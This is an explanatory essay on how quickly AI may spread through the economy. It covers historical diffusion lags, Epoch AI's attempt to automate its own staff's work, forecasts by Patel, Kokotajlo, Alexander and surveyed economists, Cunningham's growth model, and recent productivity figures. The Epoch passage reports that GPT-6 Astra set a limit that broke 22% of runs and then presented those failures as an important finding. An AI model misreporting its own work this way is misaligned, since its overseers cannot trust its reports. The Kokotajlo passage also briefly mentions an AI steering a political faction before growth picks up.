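A manufacturer building a new factory in the 1920s could plan it around unit drive from the start. Similarly, a firm that starts with AI has no old software to connect and no departments to merge. If what it sells is cheaper or better, it can take customers from older firms, and the industry changes even if those firms never reorganise. McElheran and colleagues' factory study fits this argument, because the losses from adopting AI came from older plants.

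A related argument is that a substitute for workers can spread faster than a tool for them. An illustrator may need years to learn how to get the most out of image-generating software, but a publisher can stop commissioning illustrations as soon as the software's pictures are good enough. The publisher has nothing to learn and only needs to compare the results.

Retail offers good evidence on how fast new businesses displace old ones. A 2006 study by the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in American retail's labour productivity in the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Displacement can therefore produce most of an industry's gains, even when existing businesses improve little. But many of the new shops belonged to large national chains, so established companies with money and experience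 did much of the displacing.

A new kind of business can take decades to overtake an old one. Amazon opened online in 1995, but US Census Bureau figures put online sales at about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and still only about 16% in 2025. Online shops needed warehouses and delivery networks, which a firm selling translations or software does not, so AI-based firms could grow faster in those markets. They would have a harder time in health care and education, where newcomers need official approval and weak organisations seldom close.

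### A lag or a lack of ability?

Whether the electricity and computer cases apply to AI depends largely on why its use is still limited. If AI can already do much more work than people give it, diffusion is slow, and better models may change little for years. If it can't yet do the work, low use is not evidence about the diffusion lag, and use could rise quickly once models gain the missing abilities.

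The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

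*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. It regards that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

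The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The best score in October, 65%, may still be far from success. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 98% about 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how steady improvement could replace few workers for years and then many.

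Epoch has already seen this happen with basic charting. It dropped that task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates charting in its daily work. Anthropic has reported a much larger shift in its own research, with Claude leading under 1% of the work in February 2026 and more than 26% by August. Both organisations specialise in AI, so they had unusually few obstacles to using it.

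These results support Patel's claim that missing abilities explain why AI replaces so few workers, but they don't explain why so many workers don't use it as a tool. Bick and colleagues found that, for any given task, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI. The models' abilities can't easily explain why one worker uses AI for a task and another with the same task doesn't. Some non-users may have tried it and found it no help, and people whose tasks share a description may do quite different work. But much of the difference probably comes from habit, training and employers' rules, and that part is a diffusion lag.

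Patel has since come to expect the missing abilities much sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons are AI's rapid progress in mathematics and signs that it is already speeding up AI research, where, as in mathematics, a computer can check many of the results.

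This is a change of mind about AI's abilities, not about diffusion. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their limited ability to learn makes them less productive. Patel noted that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't do a video editor's job. Mollick (2026), a business-school professor with a more favourable view of the models, makes a compatible point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers intellectual tasks done on a computer. That leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

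Nobody can test Patel's prediction that AGI would spread very quickly until an AI can reliably do a whole job and employers' delay in giving it one can be observed. Epoch's charts show that an organisation can hand over a single task quickly, but this organisation was looking for work to automate.

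## How forecasters put numbers on the lag

A diffusion lag delays AI's effects on output and jobs across the economy. It matters much less for AI research inside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can use its own new model the day it is ready. Some forecasters who seem to disagree about the lag are therefore predicting different things, either AI's effect on the whole economy or its effect on AI research.

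*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is mainly about AI research. In it, AI takes over that research and soon surpasses people, while much of the economy still works as before, so slow uptake in hospitals and law firms would not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology is mainly about the economy, and a sudden advance in a laboratory would not refute it. But they and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI could have drastic effects before it has spread widely.

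In December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that it could come before AI speeds up economic growth. New AI abilities could cause both, but with different delays. Faster growth might require AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new factories and years of competition against established firms. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for ordinary jobs, but it might still be able to steer a political faction.

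Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concedes that the comparison is loose, and growth might equally come first. An AI would also need access to money, computers or officials before it could do much, so slow diffusion might delay the point of no return too. Still, even if GDP takes twenty years to respond, AI could cause major upheaval in the meantime.

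Forecasters also disagree about how far a laboratory could get ahead of the economy. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel summarizes Erdil's estimate as around 20%, but Erdil himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years, for a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

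Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Erdil opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". If "AGI" and "full automation" mean roughly the same thing, the estimate has since become about fifteen years earlier. But nobody can work out the lag from a single date for full automation, because it combines the wait for capable AI with the wait for its spread.

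### Alexander's diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the wait for AGI separately from the wait for its adoption. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than 3 years and a 50% chance on less than 10.

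The starting point is the personal computer, which Alexander estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Alexander writes that AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. This faster growth brings the median down to 10 years.

The halving is a judgement, and the evidence for it is mixed. Revenue has grown quickly, but Bick and colleagues found that generative AI was spreading at work only about as fast as the PC had. The two periods also end at different points. The PC's 20 years end when most jobs use a computer, while the diffusion gap ends when AI does half the jobs itself. An employer can give everyone a PC without changing who does the work, so the diffusion gap may be longer than the PC's 20 years. The gap may be shorter if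 capable AI is as easy to take on as a new employee.

Almost all of the probability Alexander gives to a gap of more than 10 years comes from regulation. But Alexander notes that regulators delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years. Some jobs need no official approval, and AI's success in those would be evidence for allowing it into others.

Alexander's figures can be combined. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is under 3 years, AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

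0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%

Other routes lead to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a two-year gap. Spreading Alexander's probabilities evenly between the dates given raises the total to about 8%.

This multiplication assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, which is doubtful. AGI might arrive by 2027 because AI speeds up AI research. The same process would then soon produce systems that could manage their own introduction into companies, which is Alexander's main reason for expecting a short gap. But if AGI arrived early, employers would have little experience of AI agents, and there might be too few data centres to run it on. The 6% would become 12.5% if early arrival raised the chance of a short gap to 50%, and 2.5% if it lowered that chance to 10%.

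Alexander also estimates how long AI will take to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The median is 4 years, compared with 10 for diffusion, and Alexander concludes that superhuman AI will usually arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. If the two durations are independent, the published figures imply a roughly 60 to 70% chance of this.

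This weakens the comparison with the PC. Computers improved greatly during their 20 years, but they never became able to plan and carry out their own installation. A median based on the PC suits a technology that stays roughly the same kind of thing while it spreads, but Alexander expects AI to become a different kind of thing partway through. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, a gap somewhat shorter than the 10-year median.

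### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts at companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

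They then forecast growth, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
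| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists expected considerable progress in AI but almost no change in growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion. Many cited electrification, cars and personal computers as technologies that took decades to raise productivity. Some expected a J-curve in measured TFP. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

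The historical cases therefore influence professional forecasts directly, even though David had warned against treating them as a timetable. The survey may have strengthened that influence, since Karger and colleagues acknowledge that its forms displayed past data prominently, which could have anchored respondents to it.

The researchers also measured what the economists disagreed about. Differences over how fast AI would advance explained only 0.3% of the total variance in their growth forecasts for 2030. Differences over how a given level of AI would affect the economy explained 16%, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. However, two economists could imagine quite different machines under the label "rapid", and that difference would appear in the results as a disagreement about economics.

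Responses from a second panel suggest that growth forecasts are not very sensitive to news about AI. In February and early March 2026, economists in a separate project answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference in probability may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

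A long lag can explain the forecasts for 2030 much better than those for 2050. In the rapid scenario, capable AI exists by 2030 and has twenty years to spread by 2050. The economists' forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be about 40% higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. Even if diffusion were so slow that only half the benefit had arrived by then, the full benefit would be around 80%, a modest gain from machines that surpass people at most kinds of work. Economists who hold to these forecasts need a further reason, such as lasting shortages, political upheaval or work that people insist other people do.

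### Fast growth with a long lag

The economist Tom Cunningham finds such forecasts hard to understand. In *Taking AGI Literally*, he points out that economists' pessimistic forecasts are higher under rapid AI progress than overall. The median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1.2% a year in the rapid scenario for 2030, and a 10% chance of growth below 1.0% overall. This counts against one defence of the forecasts, that advanced AI might shrink the economy as easily as expand it, because the pessimistic forecasts should then be lower under rapid progress.

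Cunningham also answers the objection that AI would take 20 years to diffuse. The answer depends on potential output, which is what the economy could produce if everyone already used AI wherever it was profitable. Cunningham defines AGI more strictly than Alexander, as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical work through robots. There might be 100 million of these AI workers at first, about one for each advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and their number would double every year.

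In a standard model where labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by 59% even if capital stays the same. Cunningham's draft puts the increase at a third, which is too low. Capital then grows too, and potential output soon doubles every year.

Now suppose actual output follows with a half-life of 20 years, so that half of any gap between actual and potential output would close in that time. About 3.4% of the gap closes each year:

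rise in output = 3.4% × (potential output − actual output)

Starting from an output of 1, this gives:

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |

After five years the economy produces only 9% of its potential output, yet it is almost three times its original size. A long lag leaves the economy far below what it could produce, but growth can still be fast if potential output rises fast enough.

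In a gentler case, AI raises potential output by 50% at once and nothing further happens. With a half-life of 10 years, 6.7% of the gap between actual and potential output closes in the first year, adding about 3.3% to output. With a half-life of 3 years, the first year adds about 10%. Even with a half-life of 20 years, it adds 1.7%, more than recent annual TFP growth. The gains then shrink every year. With a 10-year half-life, the tenth year adds 1.8% of the original output.

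Under the half-life formula, a one-off improvement adds most to output in the first year, whereas electric motors spread along an S-shaped curve that started slowly. If AI began at 5% of production and spread at the speed of factory motors, the same 50% improvement would add only about 0.4% to output in the first year, and the yearly gain would peak at 1.9% about 19 years later. Half the benefit would have arrived by then, much as with a 20-year half-life, but the half-life formula adds 1.7% in the first year. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the size of the benefit and roughly on how long half of it takes to arrive, yet differ about fourfold on the first year's gain.

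The S-curve slows growth much less in Cunningham's own example. If a tenth of production has adopted AI by year 5, and full adoption would make the economy 32 times larger, output has already quadrupled.

The weak point is the assumption that potential output keeps doubling. More AI workers need more chips, power and raw materials, and Cunningham accepts that fixed inputs such as land and energy must eventually limit growth. A more immediate limit is work that AI still can't do. If every building project needs a human electrician, a million extra AI architects won't get many more buildings finished. Cunningham replies that an economy with such bottlenecks doesn't yet have AGI. But under that definition, the calculation has little bearing on Alexander's AGI, which can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs but may not be able to do electrical wiring.

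### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

According to the figures Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, American output per hour grew by an average of 1.9% a year in the five years to 2025, and total factor productivity by 1.0%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

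Economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI caused the recent pickup in productivity growth to above 2%, which someone who expects a J-curve could take as the start of the upturn. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors older than the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis by June 2026 and found that AI use was growing rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all, which makes a large effect on the whole economy unlikely.

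The boom in data centres makes the figures harder to interpret. Output per hour rises when workers have more equipment, even if they don't use it especially well. If capital per hour grows by 3% and capital earns a third of income, output per hour rises by 1% with no gain in TFP. Some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth in capital per hour to account for a larger share of productivity gains than in the past. TFP growth is therefore a better sign of an upturn than output per hour, though it too misses hidden investment.

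The business cycle can produce a similar pickup. When companies are nervous about hiring but still have customers, they get more work out of their existing staff, and output per hour rises for a while. Statisticians also revise their estimates of output and hours, sometimes years later. A downward revision of half a percentage point would cut 2% growth to 1.5%. A few good quarters are therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

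The 2.1% figure is close to what economists in the survey expected if AI progress is slow. Their median forecast for annual growth in output per hour in 2025–29 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. But the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, and much of the extra growth would come near the end of the period. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the rapid scenario.
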